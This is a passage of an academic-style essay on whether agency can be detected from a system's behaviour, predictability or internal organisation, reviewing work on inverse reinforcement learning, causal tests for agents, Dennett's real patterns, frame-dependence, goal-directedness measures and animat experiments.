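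McDermott's argument assumes that optimising a program preserves everything that matters about it, but optimisation can change the process by which the program gets its answer. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, may replace "2 + 3" with "5" before the program runs. The compiled program prints the right answer without adding. If reasoning is a process, as adding is, it may have taken place when the table was filled and not when the machine replies. Block's example is therefore persuasive to people who think an intelligent system must reason as it replies, but people who think stored results of reasoning are enough have little reason to accept his verdict.

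### One policy, many goals

Someone who thinks behaviour settles agency could drop the requirement that an agent think, and define an agent as something that pursues a goal. The question would then be whether a system's complete policy reveals its goal. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer goals from behaviour, representing a goal as a reward function that scores each action in each situation.

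Researchers have long known that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The standard reference is a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal because they all earn the same score. Researchers can exclude this case by requiring that the observed policy do better than the alternatives.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify an ambiguity that is harder to remove. People make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how they turn their wants into actions. The paper calls the second part a planner, p, which takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Even if the observer already knows a person's complete policy and how the environment works, for any reward function there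 is some planner that turns it into that policy.

A single choice is enough to show the problem. Someone who can have tea or coffee takes tea, and would do so whenever this choice came up. Three accounts fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | tea |
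| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | tea |

It would be natural to choose the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they prove that this doesn't help. Let (p, R) be the simplest pair that fits a policy. A short instruction, "apply p to R", recovers the policy. From the policy, another short instruction produces each kind of account in the table. For the rational planner, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. For the anti-rational planner, it also puts a minus sign before the rewards. For the indifferent planner, it builds the policy into the planner and sets all the rewards to zero. Hence, for each of the three:

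K(account) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions. Since (p, R) was the simplest pair, all three accounts are within c of the minimum. The result depends on the programming language, because somebody could invent a language in which one favoured account takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short.

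The same reasoning applies to a realistic account of a person. If a planner and a set of rewards together fit the person's behaviour, so do the opposite rewards combined with a planner that reverses every reward before using it. The reversed account adds only two minus signs, but a helper who relied on it would try to give the person what they least wanted.

Simplicity may even count against the realistic account. In experiments on a bias called anchoring, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, changed how much people would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account has to include such details about people's errors, so it is longer than the three simple accounts, which leave them out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and present it as a conjecture.

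They assume that the person has preferences. But the last row of the table describes something that has no preferences and simply takes tea. If that account fits as well as the others and is about as simple, we can't tell from the policy whether there is a goal, let alone which one.

People nevertheless routinely judge each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. For example, if an observer assumes that people usually choose what they prefer, someone's taking tea is evidence that they want it. Someone who infers agency from behaviour can rely on such assumptions, but then the conclusion no longer rests on behaviour alone. Assuming that something has preferences and usually acts on them also comes close to assuming that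 it is an agent.

### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, go further by letting the observer choose the system's imagined surroundings as well as its goal. They describe a system's behaviour as a transducer. At each step, a transducer gives a probability for each possible output. After it produces an output and receives an input, it becomes a transducer that gives the probabilities for the next step. The definition doesn't include internal states, so two systems with the same policy are the same transducer. A clock stopped at 4:10 is an especially simple transducer, since it always displays 4:10 and then becomes the same transducer again.

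The system interacts with a second transducer, called a teleo-environment, which takes the system's outputs and sends back inputs. At each step the teleo-environment also produces a signal, hidden from the system, for "success" or "no success". A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success. The teleo-environment represents both the goal an observer attributes to the system and the surroundings the observer supposes the system believes it is in. These need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

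McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is deterministic (involves no chance) exactly when it is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment.

A policy that involves chance cannot be the only optimal one. If a system at some point tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right, its policy is an equal mixture of two others, one more likely to go left and one more likely to go right. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well.

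For a deterministic policy, McGregor and colleagues construct a teleo-environment that gives a 3/4 chance of success at each step for as long as the system follows the policy exactly. After the first departure, success becomes impossible. The stopped clock's policy is to display 4:10 forever. Suppose each step lasts a minute. The stopped clock fails n times in a row with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A working clock that starts at 4:10 moves on to 4:11 in the second minute. It has only two chances of success, so the probability that it never succeeds is 1/16.

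Every deterministic system behaves optimally for some task, so McGregor and colleagues doubt that observers can use this kind of optimality to separate agents from non-agents, even in principle. The test does not rule out goals in systems that involve chance either. If success is impossible, all policies are equally good, so even a random system counts as optimal, though not uniquely.

Determinism is also not a reliable sign of agency when a system has limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues give a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, in which a driver needs to take the second exit from a motorway, but all the exits look the same and the driver cannot remember passing any. A driver who always turns off leaves at the first exit, and one who never turns off misses the second, so every deterministic rule fails. A driver who turns off with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability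 (1 − p) × p, which is highest at p = 1/2, so tossing a fair coin at each exit is the single best policy without memory.

McGregor and colleagues study when it is consistent to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether true agency requires something more. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that the stopped clock is an agent. They also think their framework misses a crucial part of Dennett's view, that treating something as an agent is far more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect it is rarely if ever useful to say that a system believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does.

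Even if the observer must use the system's real surroundings and can choose only the goal, some goal will still make the system's behaviour optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever the policy does makes that policy optimal in any surroundings. For example, a stopped clock on a real kitchen wall is optimal under a reward for showing 4:10. The observer also has to rule out such goals, and behaviour doesn't determine which ones to rule out.

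### Changing the world instead of watching it

A more promising way to infer agency from behaviour is to test what a system does when its actions begin to have different effects. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a firm with a rock. A profit-maximising firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

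Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three, which can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if not. The causal diagram has two levels:

```
What happens on one run:       move → position → reward

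What the mouse's rule          ice → decision rule ← cheese
responds to:
```

The ice determines how the mouse's move affects its position, and the location of the cheese determines how the mouse's position affects the reward. The arrows on the lower level stand for the results of experiments. An experimenter changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese, lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated runs, and sees whether it settles on a different rule. Without the chance to learn, even a very capable mouse would have no reason to change its rule.

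The two probabilities determine the best move in each case. In the original set-up, heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

| Chance of ending up where it heads | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it heads right | Success if it heads left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | left |
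| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | right |

A wind-up toy that always heads right looks exactly like a well-adapted mouse in the first row, however long we watch, but differs from it in the second and third rows.

Experiments can also show what the mouse's goal is. If the experimenter determines whether the mouse gets cheese regardless of its position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese. But the mouse keeps adapting to the cheese's location as long as its move makes a difference. Kenton and colleagues' procedure uses such results to label the move as a decision and the reward as the goal.

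The test handles accidental success well. The stopped clock fails it because the clock would still show 4:10 whatever effect that had. The test also works when a system makes only one choice between two options. Kenton and colleagues point out that Orseau and colleagues' method has trouble with such cases, because the behaviour is so simple that mentioning a goal cannot shorten its description.

Suppose someone keeps choosing tea over coffee, and the tea is usually on the left. An experimenter can move the tea to the right to test whether the person wants tea or just takes whatever is on the left. Someone who wants tea will still take it, while someone who takes whatever is on the left will now take coffee. But an anti-rational person who hates tea and always picks the worst option will also still take the tea, so the test can't distinguish them from someone who wants it. Kenton and colleagues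 avoid this problem by assuming that agents choose what is best for them.

The test doesn't exclude lookup tables either. After each run, the mouse can observe whether it slipped and whether it found the cheese, so there are four possible observations. A table for 21 runs would need the 1.47 trillion entries calculated earlier, plus one for the first move. Suppose each entry held the move a good learner would make after one sequence of observations. The table would then adapt as well as the learner for the whole experiment, because a complete policy specifies what a system does after every history, including those in which the ice or the cheese changes. Interventions reveal parts of the policy that ordinary observation would miss, but they cannot distinguish two systems with the same policy.

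Both original corridor programs fail the test. If "right" began to move the token left, the table reader would keep reading its table and the planner would keep calculating with its outdated model of the corridor. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about thermostats. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. The thermostat is therefore not an agent on its own, although the thermostat together with the process that created it is. The same is true of most AI systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy usually does not.

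Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that only agents' decisions respond to changes in the way the test detects. The proof therefore assumes, rather than shows, that anything that adapts in this way is an agent.

The results also depend on the experimenter's choice of variables for the diagram, which Kenton and colleagues call a frame. If the diagram of the mouse leaves out the reward, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. The level of detail can also change the number of agents. In one common design for AI systems, a "critic" learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" picks the action that the critic rates highest. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents, an actor that seeks high ratings and a critic that seeks accurate predictions, while a coarser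 diagram contains one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate.

Kenton and colleagues do not accept every count of agents that their procedure produces. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure treats all their decisions as those of a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and hope to fix it, so they already have a view about how many agents there are before the experiment begins.

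## Does accurate prediction show that something is an agent?

If people can predict a system better by attributing goals to it, they have learned something about it, but they have not necessarily shown that it is an agent. How much the goals help depends on how the observer would otherwise make the prediction, and a well-informed observer has more ways to make it.

### A probability that falls while the system stays the same

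In the example of the eight moves, the observer's 32 goals gave the record a probability of 2⁻⁵ and the 256 tables gave it 2⁻⁸, so the probability of "agent" was 8/9. Now the observer opens the system's casing and finds eight light sensors. One of them controls the steering, but the observer can't tell which. That leaves eight possible reflexes, and only one of them would produce the eight moves in the record. If the observer replaces the tables with these reflexes, the device models give the record a probability of 1/8, or 2⁻³:

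P(agent | record) = (½ × 2⁻⁵) ÷ (½ × 2⁻⁵ + ½ × 2⁻³) = 1/5

Neither the system nor the record has changed. However long the observer watches, the probability that the system is an agent stays at 1/5 as long as the goal and the reflex predict the same moves. But the observer could raise it again, to 4/5, by finding a better list with only two goals, one of which fits.

A doctor may think that a patient probably has an infection and change her mind after a blood test, although the patient's condition has not changed. Likewise, if there is a fact about whether the system is an agent, an observer who lowers the probability that it is one has corrected an estimate. The constitutive claim that being an agent is nothing more than being easiest to predict as one runs into difficulty, because it implies that the system was an agent until the observer opened the casing and still is one for a neighbour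 who never looked inside. The Axionic papers are meant to make it impossible for a system to lose agent status in this way.

The calculation also assumes that a system cannot be both an agent and a device, but a system may pursue a goal by means of a reflex. Every agent with a body works by some mechanism. If neuroscientists found a short mechanical rule that predicted people's movements, the same calculation would lower the probability that people are agents, and few would accept that conclusion.

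### The Martians and the real pattern

Nozick's Martians, who predict human movements particle by particle, are the extreme case of a well-informed observer. A Martian who could calculate the eight moves in advance would give the record a probability of 1, and the probability of "agent" would fall to 1/33. Dennett thought it would be "intolerable" if something were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He replied that the Martians miss a pattern.

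Dennett illustrated this with a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and ask the caller, who is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour, to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating everything that happens on the route, including a collision that the driver avoids five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success with so little information looks like magic. Dennett noticed a flaw in the story, since a Martian who competes against a human already treats that human as having beliefs. He concluded that beings who observe, predict and communicate have to take the intentional stance at least towards themselves.

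Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explained what makes a pattern real. Take a picture of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot, as a "bit map", takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with some dots wrong, the sender can describe the bars briefly and then identify the wrong dots. When a fraction p of the dots is wrong, an efficient code for the errors takes about

900 × [ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) ] bits

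Specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits if 1% of them are wrong and 730 bits if 25% are. If half are wrong, it takes 900 bits, and the bars can no longer be detected. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can think of it.

By this definition, finding the light sensors does not make the goal pattern any less real. If a model gives a record a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, people who agreed on the code beforehand can write the record in n bits. The eight moves take eight bits with the tables, the same as with the bit map, but five with the goals and three with the reflexes. The goals therefore give a shorter description than the bit map, whether or not anybody has found the reflexes. Dennett's definition compares the goals only with the bit map, while Orseau and colleagues' calculation compares them with whatever mechanical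 models the observer has.

His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Anyone who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly. Somebody could arrange trillions of these cells to run a chess program. A person who recognised the program could then predict the grid by working out the best chess move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. This person already knows all the physics of the grid, so learning more physics could not show that the chess-playing pattern was an illusion.

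### Is a real pattern enough?

Dennett's reply establishes that mentioning goals can shorten a description of behaviour for everyone, including the Martians. It is less clear that having such a description makes something an agent. The pattern it captures is in the behaviour, so both corridor programs have it. Dennett accepted that this pattern need not match any pattern inside the system, so someone who thinks that an agent must plan will accept it as, at most, evidence of agency.

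It is also easy to find a description shorter than the bit map. "It wants to get to the bottom" describes a rock rolling down a hill in far fewer bits than a list of its positions. We could exclude the rock by requiring the description in terms of goals to beat every mechanical description too, but then the Martians' mechanical descriptions of people could again disqualify people as agents. Dennett accepted that physical predictions are better than intentional ones and answered that they usually require too much calculation, but the Martians can do those calculations.

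A better answer would be to compare the shortest possible description of a system in terms of goals with the shortest possible description in terms of rules, even if nobody has found either yet. A cleverer observer might then discover that a system had never been an agent, but the discovery would not change the system's status. The drawback is that the goal-based description could never be much shorter than the rule-based one, as Orseau and colleagues found when they considered every computable rule.

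Dennett also allowed that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well overall, but they disagree about some cases, such as whether she will order steak or lobster, and each is sometimes wrong where the other is right. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which theory gives her real beliefs, in which case the choice would be "up to the observer". This is a large concession about what Ella believes, but it doesn't affect whether she is a believer, since both theories treat her as one.

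### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. They call these choices a reference frame. Their definition of agency, which they take largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, has four conditions, and they argue that each requires an arbitrary choice. A thermostat can illustrate all four:

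| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Two options for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | The box on the wall, or the box and the heater |
| Source of action: the system starts its own actions | Which variables to include in the causal model | The thermostat alone, or the thermostat and its designers |
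| Normativity: the system has a goal | Which goals count as meaningful | Any goal that fits its output, or only goals that help to predict it |
| Adaptivity: the system adjusts its output to suit the goal | Which changes count as adapting | Turning on the heater in the cold, or only changing the rule for doing so |

Without some limit on what counts as a goal, even a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C. A working thermostat may or may not count as adaptive, because its output changes with the temperature but the rule connecting the two never changes.

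Whether a system appears goal-directed can depend on where the observer draws its boundary, as Samengo (2017) shows in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. She considers a process goal-directed if many different starting states lead to few final states, so that entropy falls. Imagine 100 gas molecules in two chambers. A "demon", imagined by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, operates a door between them and lets molecules pass only from right to left. At first it takes 100 bits to specify which chamber each molecule is in. At the end they are all on the left and it takes none, so the gas behaves as if its goal were to shrink. But the demon's memory now contains the information about where the molecules started. If the observer includes the demon in the system, entropy stays the same and the apparent goal disappears.

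Samengo concludes that observers ascribe purpose when they cannot see where the order comes from, or when keeping track of it would take too much effort. Someone who notices the demon no longer needs to say that the gas wants anything. But observers cannot ascribe a purpose to just any system, because entropy has to fall inside the chosen boundary. Predictive accuracy also limits the choice, since "the gas wants to shrink" becomes a worse model if the demon operates only on weekdays.

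### Does frame-dependence mean that anything goes?

Physicists also speak of reference frames. A train passenger may be moving at 100 km/h relative to the track and stationary relative to the seat. Speed is still objective, because it has one value in any given frame and a simple rule converts it from one frame to another.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that people should state their frame when they call something an agent. They do not show that every system is an agent in one reasonable frame and not in another. On causes and adaptation, for example, they claim only that the verdict varies in some or many cases. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof and leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest choosing one for its power to predict or explain.

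Some of the choices also seem to be about what words mean. People can agree on everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it adapts, just as they can agree on the height of a hill and disagree about whether it is a mountain. Abel and colleagues expect agency to remain frame-dependent however people refine the definition. But a definition that specified exactly which changes count as adapting would leave the observer with one fewer choice.

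*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also notes that whether an observer judges something to be an agent depends on the level of agency they have in mind. Most methods based on the intentional stance start from what the paper calls level 1, whereas people discussing morality and free will usually assume level 4. The paper therefore seeks a formal definition of agency for systems that determine their own actions.

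Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) provide something like the conversion rule that Abel and colleagues lack in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They define when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. Roughly, making a change in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the change first and then making it in the coarse model. They prove that this holds for a simple version of the actor and critic, which Kenton and colleagues described both as two agents and as one. The two counts are therefore compatible descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail.

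Jørgensen and colleagues also address the trivial case of a system described as indifferent to all outcomes. This description fits any behaviour, and they point out that it makes no false predictions but no informative ones either. They call an agent "non-trivial" only if its decision rule differs between at least two settings of everything else in the model. They then prove a limit on what a change of frame can do. If the parts of a supposed agent keep to fixed rules whatever the rest of the system does, the whole is not a non-trivial agent in a coarse model that is faithful and preserves every distinction in the information on which the decision depends.

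A simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues shows how treating a country as a single agent can fail. It modelled five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same.

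| How each country decided | Error, countries as agents | Error, no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes with payments for the effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, picked at random | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The researchers chose to treat the countries as agents, but their choice did not determine whether this would work. The failure in the last row applies only to the one formula they tried for a country's preferences, so a different formula might do better.

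### The case against measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and some of their examples target MEG. In one, a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as pursuing it. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

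In both cases the mouse's choice makes no difference to its score. If it can go left or right, the goal model gives each move a probability of ½ for every value of β, so:

MEG = ln ½ − ln ½ = 0

Rajcic and Søgaard concede that MEG is 0 when there is no cheese. They object that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. But this shows only that a grid without cheese can't test whether the mouse wants cheese, just as offering someone two identical cups of tea doesn't reveal whether they like tea. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure might cope better, because it allows for limited abilities. However, its formula divides by the difference between the best possible result and a random one. Here that difference is zero, so the measure gives no score, which seems reasonable when the situation can't test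 for the goal.

Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. Experiments can distinguish some of these possibilities. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe an established test in which experimenters move the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it had a goal and not just a habit. Abel and Ho also point out that some differences between goals are only differences of notation, since doubling every score in a utility function, for example, leaves all preferences the same. But if a mouse has only ever encountered cheddar, there may be no fact about whether it wants cheddar specifically or cheese in general.

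The observer's language for goals also affects what the observer can predict. Imagine a woman who walks through two rooms, turns left or right in each, and wants only to make the same turn both times. Let r₁ and r₂ be rewards that depend only on the turn she makes in the first and second rooms. The two good routes, left-left and right-right, earn this much between them:

r₁(left) + r₂(left) + r₁(right) + r₂(right)

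Together, the two bad routes earn the same total as the two good routes, so no choice of rewards can make both good routes better than both bad ones. Abel and Ho report a theorem that for every finite environment, there is some way of dividing policies into good and bad that rewards of this kind cannot express. If the woman chose her first turn at random, an observer limited to such rewards could predict her second turn no better than chance, even though her goal and first turn determine it.

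Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese, each choosing in response to what the other will do. They argue the calculations quickly become impossible as the number of choices grows. This is a serious practical limit, but they acknowledge that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard challenge attempts to find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They then trained probes to tell which task a network had been given from its raw weights, the numbers it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly, since different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

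The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that these probes could not extract the information from the network's weights. The weights determine what the network does with every possible point, so anyone could run it on both tasks and see which one it does better, unless it does equally well on both. The weights therefore contain the information in most cases. It is also a stretch to say that a network trained to sort points has a goal.

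Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard and agree that behaviour alone is not enough. They had more success with a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Their better probe identified about 70% of the squares on the grid correctly. Its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. The model's moves were optimal 82.5% of the time on the map recovered by the probe and about 87% of the time on the real grid, so the recovered map predicted the moves slightly less well than the real grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the recovered map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal.

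Finding information with probes also doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model's own position was different. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all the layers at once at certain other points in the text.

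## Is internal complexity a sign of agency, or does organisation matter instead?

To tell whether a system is an agent from its internals, one could measure their complexity or look for a particular arrangement of parts, however many there are. The corridor programs suggest that complexity is a poor guide, since the length of the corridor determines whether the planner or the table reader is more complex.

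### Complexity as a quantity

A thing can be complex by one measure and simple by another. Armstrong and Mindermann used description length, the length of the shortest program that produces the thing. If somebody tosses a coin n times and records the results as ones and zeros, there are 2ⁿ possible records, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than the record. Such programs can therefore produce fewer than one record in a million. So a long random string is almost as complex as a string of its length can be, but it is not an agent.

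A string does nothing, so a mechanism may be a fairer example. We can turn the string into one by using it to fill the table for a corridor of a thousand squares with random moves. Each entry is a choice among three moves and takes log₂ 3 bits to describe, so the million entries take about 1.58 million bits, while the planner fits in a few lines. Yet the token would soon stop or move back and forth between two squares, usually far from its target.

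If complexity is measured by the number of interacting parts, a hurricane is far more complex than a bacterium because it contains vastly more molecules. Yet the bacterium is the more plausible agent.

An agent probably doesn't have to be complex, either. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal goal-seeker, AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and rules out those that conflict with what has happened so far. Each remaining program q gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so shorter programs count more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted sum of future rewards, assuming that it will choose its later actions in the same way. This definition fits in one line of mathematics, which makes AIXI much simpler than a bacterium by description length, even though Hutter designed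 it to pursue reward in any environment that a program can simulate.

If complexity is measured by the computation a system needs, AIXI is too complex for any computer to run, because it would have to know what every program eventually outputs. Even a version limited to programs of at most 100 bits would have to consider more than 10³⁰ of them. But computation alone does not make a system an agent, since a program can do an enormous amount of it just by counting to 10³⁰ before it outputs "left".

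AIXI is only a definition, so it doesn't show that a simple agent could exist with limited resources. A real system that acts well in a varied world has to store what it has learned, which takes many parts. Complexity may therefore be a rough sign of capability, but it is weak evidence of agency, because livers and many other things that nobody takes for agents have billions of interacting parts.

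### A minimum number of parts

Agency may require a minimum level of complexity. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) argue for such an "agency threshold" in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*. They define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. They count sorting inputs into categories as modelling. An elementary particle has no parts in which to store the result, so it cannot be an agent, but they think a system of four electrons could have enough structure.

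The quantitative part of the argument is sound. A system with k internal two-state parts can distinguish at most 2ᵏ kinds of input, so it needs at least one such part to treat hot and cold differently later on. But this minimum is very low. Barzegar and colleagues allow that even one electron might qualify as an agent if it could sort its interactions by its spin and position, though they admit this is counterintuitive. They also hold that an atom can count as an agent in a theory that treats it as a collection of particles, but not in one that treats it as a single thing.

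The threshold does little to support complexity as a criterion. Barzegar and colleagues state that having parts is not enough for agency, and that even an extremely complex system is not an agent if it doesn't interact with its surroundings. On their account, agency depends on what the parts do with the information they receive. Their definition also seems to include an ordinary thermostat, whose metal strip sorts temperatures into two kinds and switches the heater accordingly.

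### Systems that produce themselves

Other researchers look for a more demanding kind of organisation. In AI, this is often a model of the world and a search over plans. Researchers in the enactive tradition, which explains minds by how living things sustain themselves, start from the organisation of a cell.

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed earlier definitions of an agent and found that they shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They turned this idea into three conditions, which Abel and colleagues later adapted.

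The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent got its boundary this way, whoever drew the boundary would need another observer to draw theirs, and so on without end. A cell stops the regress because its metabolism makes the membrane that holds the metabolism together. This argument shows at most that some observers must have boundaries of their own, not that everything they identify as an agent must have one too.

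The asymmetry condition requires the system to be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues rejected two simple ways of making this precise. An agent need not supply the energy for its actions, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Statistical measures of influence are no better, because they can hardly distinguish a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it. Instead, they require the agent to change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

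dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The first two equations are symmetric between agent and environment. The third applies only during a limited period T, when the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p. The diver's muscles end the contact with the rock, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

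The normativity condition requires the system to succeed or fail by a standard of its own. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they serve none of the person's goals. A planet cannot fail to follow its orbit. Here is how Barandiaran and colleagues apply all three conditions:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
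| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell during passive osmosis | yes | no | yes | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The verdicts concern particular interactions, so the person with tremors is still an agent when doing something else.

A hurricane is a harder case than gas in a container because, like a bacterium, it keeps itself going. Its winds draw heat from the sea, and the heat drives the winds. But the hurricane doesn't regulate this exchange. The surrounding air steers it, even over cold water, where it weakens, whereas a bacterium turns away from poison. The enactive conditions can therefore explain why the bacterium is the better candidate for agency despite having fewer parts.

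In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the same conditions to language models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. A language model does not produce or maintain itself, and it is unclear whether "the system" is the text being processed, the network or the hardware. Its standards come from a training process that people designed, and nothing it does puts its existence at risk. It partly meets the asymmetry condition. A prompt sets it going, but its output becomes part of its next input, and memory, planning and tools give it more control over what follows.

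Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models can identify their mistakes when asked but never notice them unprompted, which they mention as a sign that the models lack their own norms. That evidence is out of date, since models trained to reason often correct themselves partway through an answer. The argument about where the standards come from does not depend on that evidence. But people also get many of their standards from parents and teachers. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that a person makes social norms their own and that failing to meet them affects the person's identity. Applying this test to a language model would require explaining what it takes for training to give a system norms of its own.

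### The two animats

Integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, measures a different kind of organisation, which is how far a system's parts constrain one another. An AND gate, for example, is on only if both its inputs were on, so when it is on, we can rule out three of the four possible earlier states of the inputs. The theory's central quantity, Φ, is roughly the information lost by cutting a system at its weakest point. Φ is above zero for two switches that each copy the other, because any cut loses information, but it is zero if only one copies the other, because the switch being copied is then unconstrained by the one copying it.

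In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) studied such differences in simulated creatures called animats. Each animat is three squares wide and moves along the bottom of a world 16 squares across. It has two sensors with a gap between them, two motors and up to four internal elements. Blocks fall one at a time from a height of 36 squares, drifting left or right. In the simplest task, the animat has to catch blocks one square wide and avoid those three squares wide. A sensor registers only whether a block is above it, so the animat has to combine readings from different moments to tell which way the block is drifting.

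The researchers started with 100 animats whose parts were not connected. They tested each on 128 blocks, copied the better ones more often, with random mutations, and repeated this for 60,000 generations. They ran this process 50 times for each task. In the simplest task, 13 of the 50 runs produced animats with perfect scores, and six of those 13 lines had evolved feedback connections. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two of the animats with perfect scores. Signals run only forwards in one animat's brain, so its Φ is zero. The other has two internal elements that feed back to each other, which gives this pair a Φ above zero.

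Albantakis argues that only the brain with feedback contains a causally autonomous entity, with a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. The brain without feedback is a cascade of switches, and any boundary around some of them would be arbitrary. Both animats can be described as trying to catch the small blocks, so Albantakis concludes that we cannot infer agency from apparently goal-directed behaviour.

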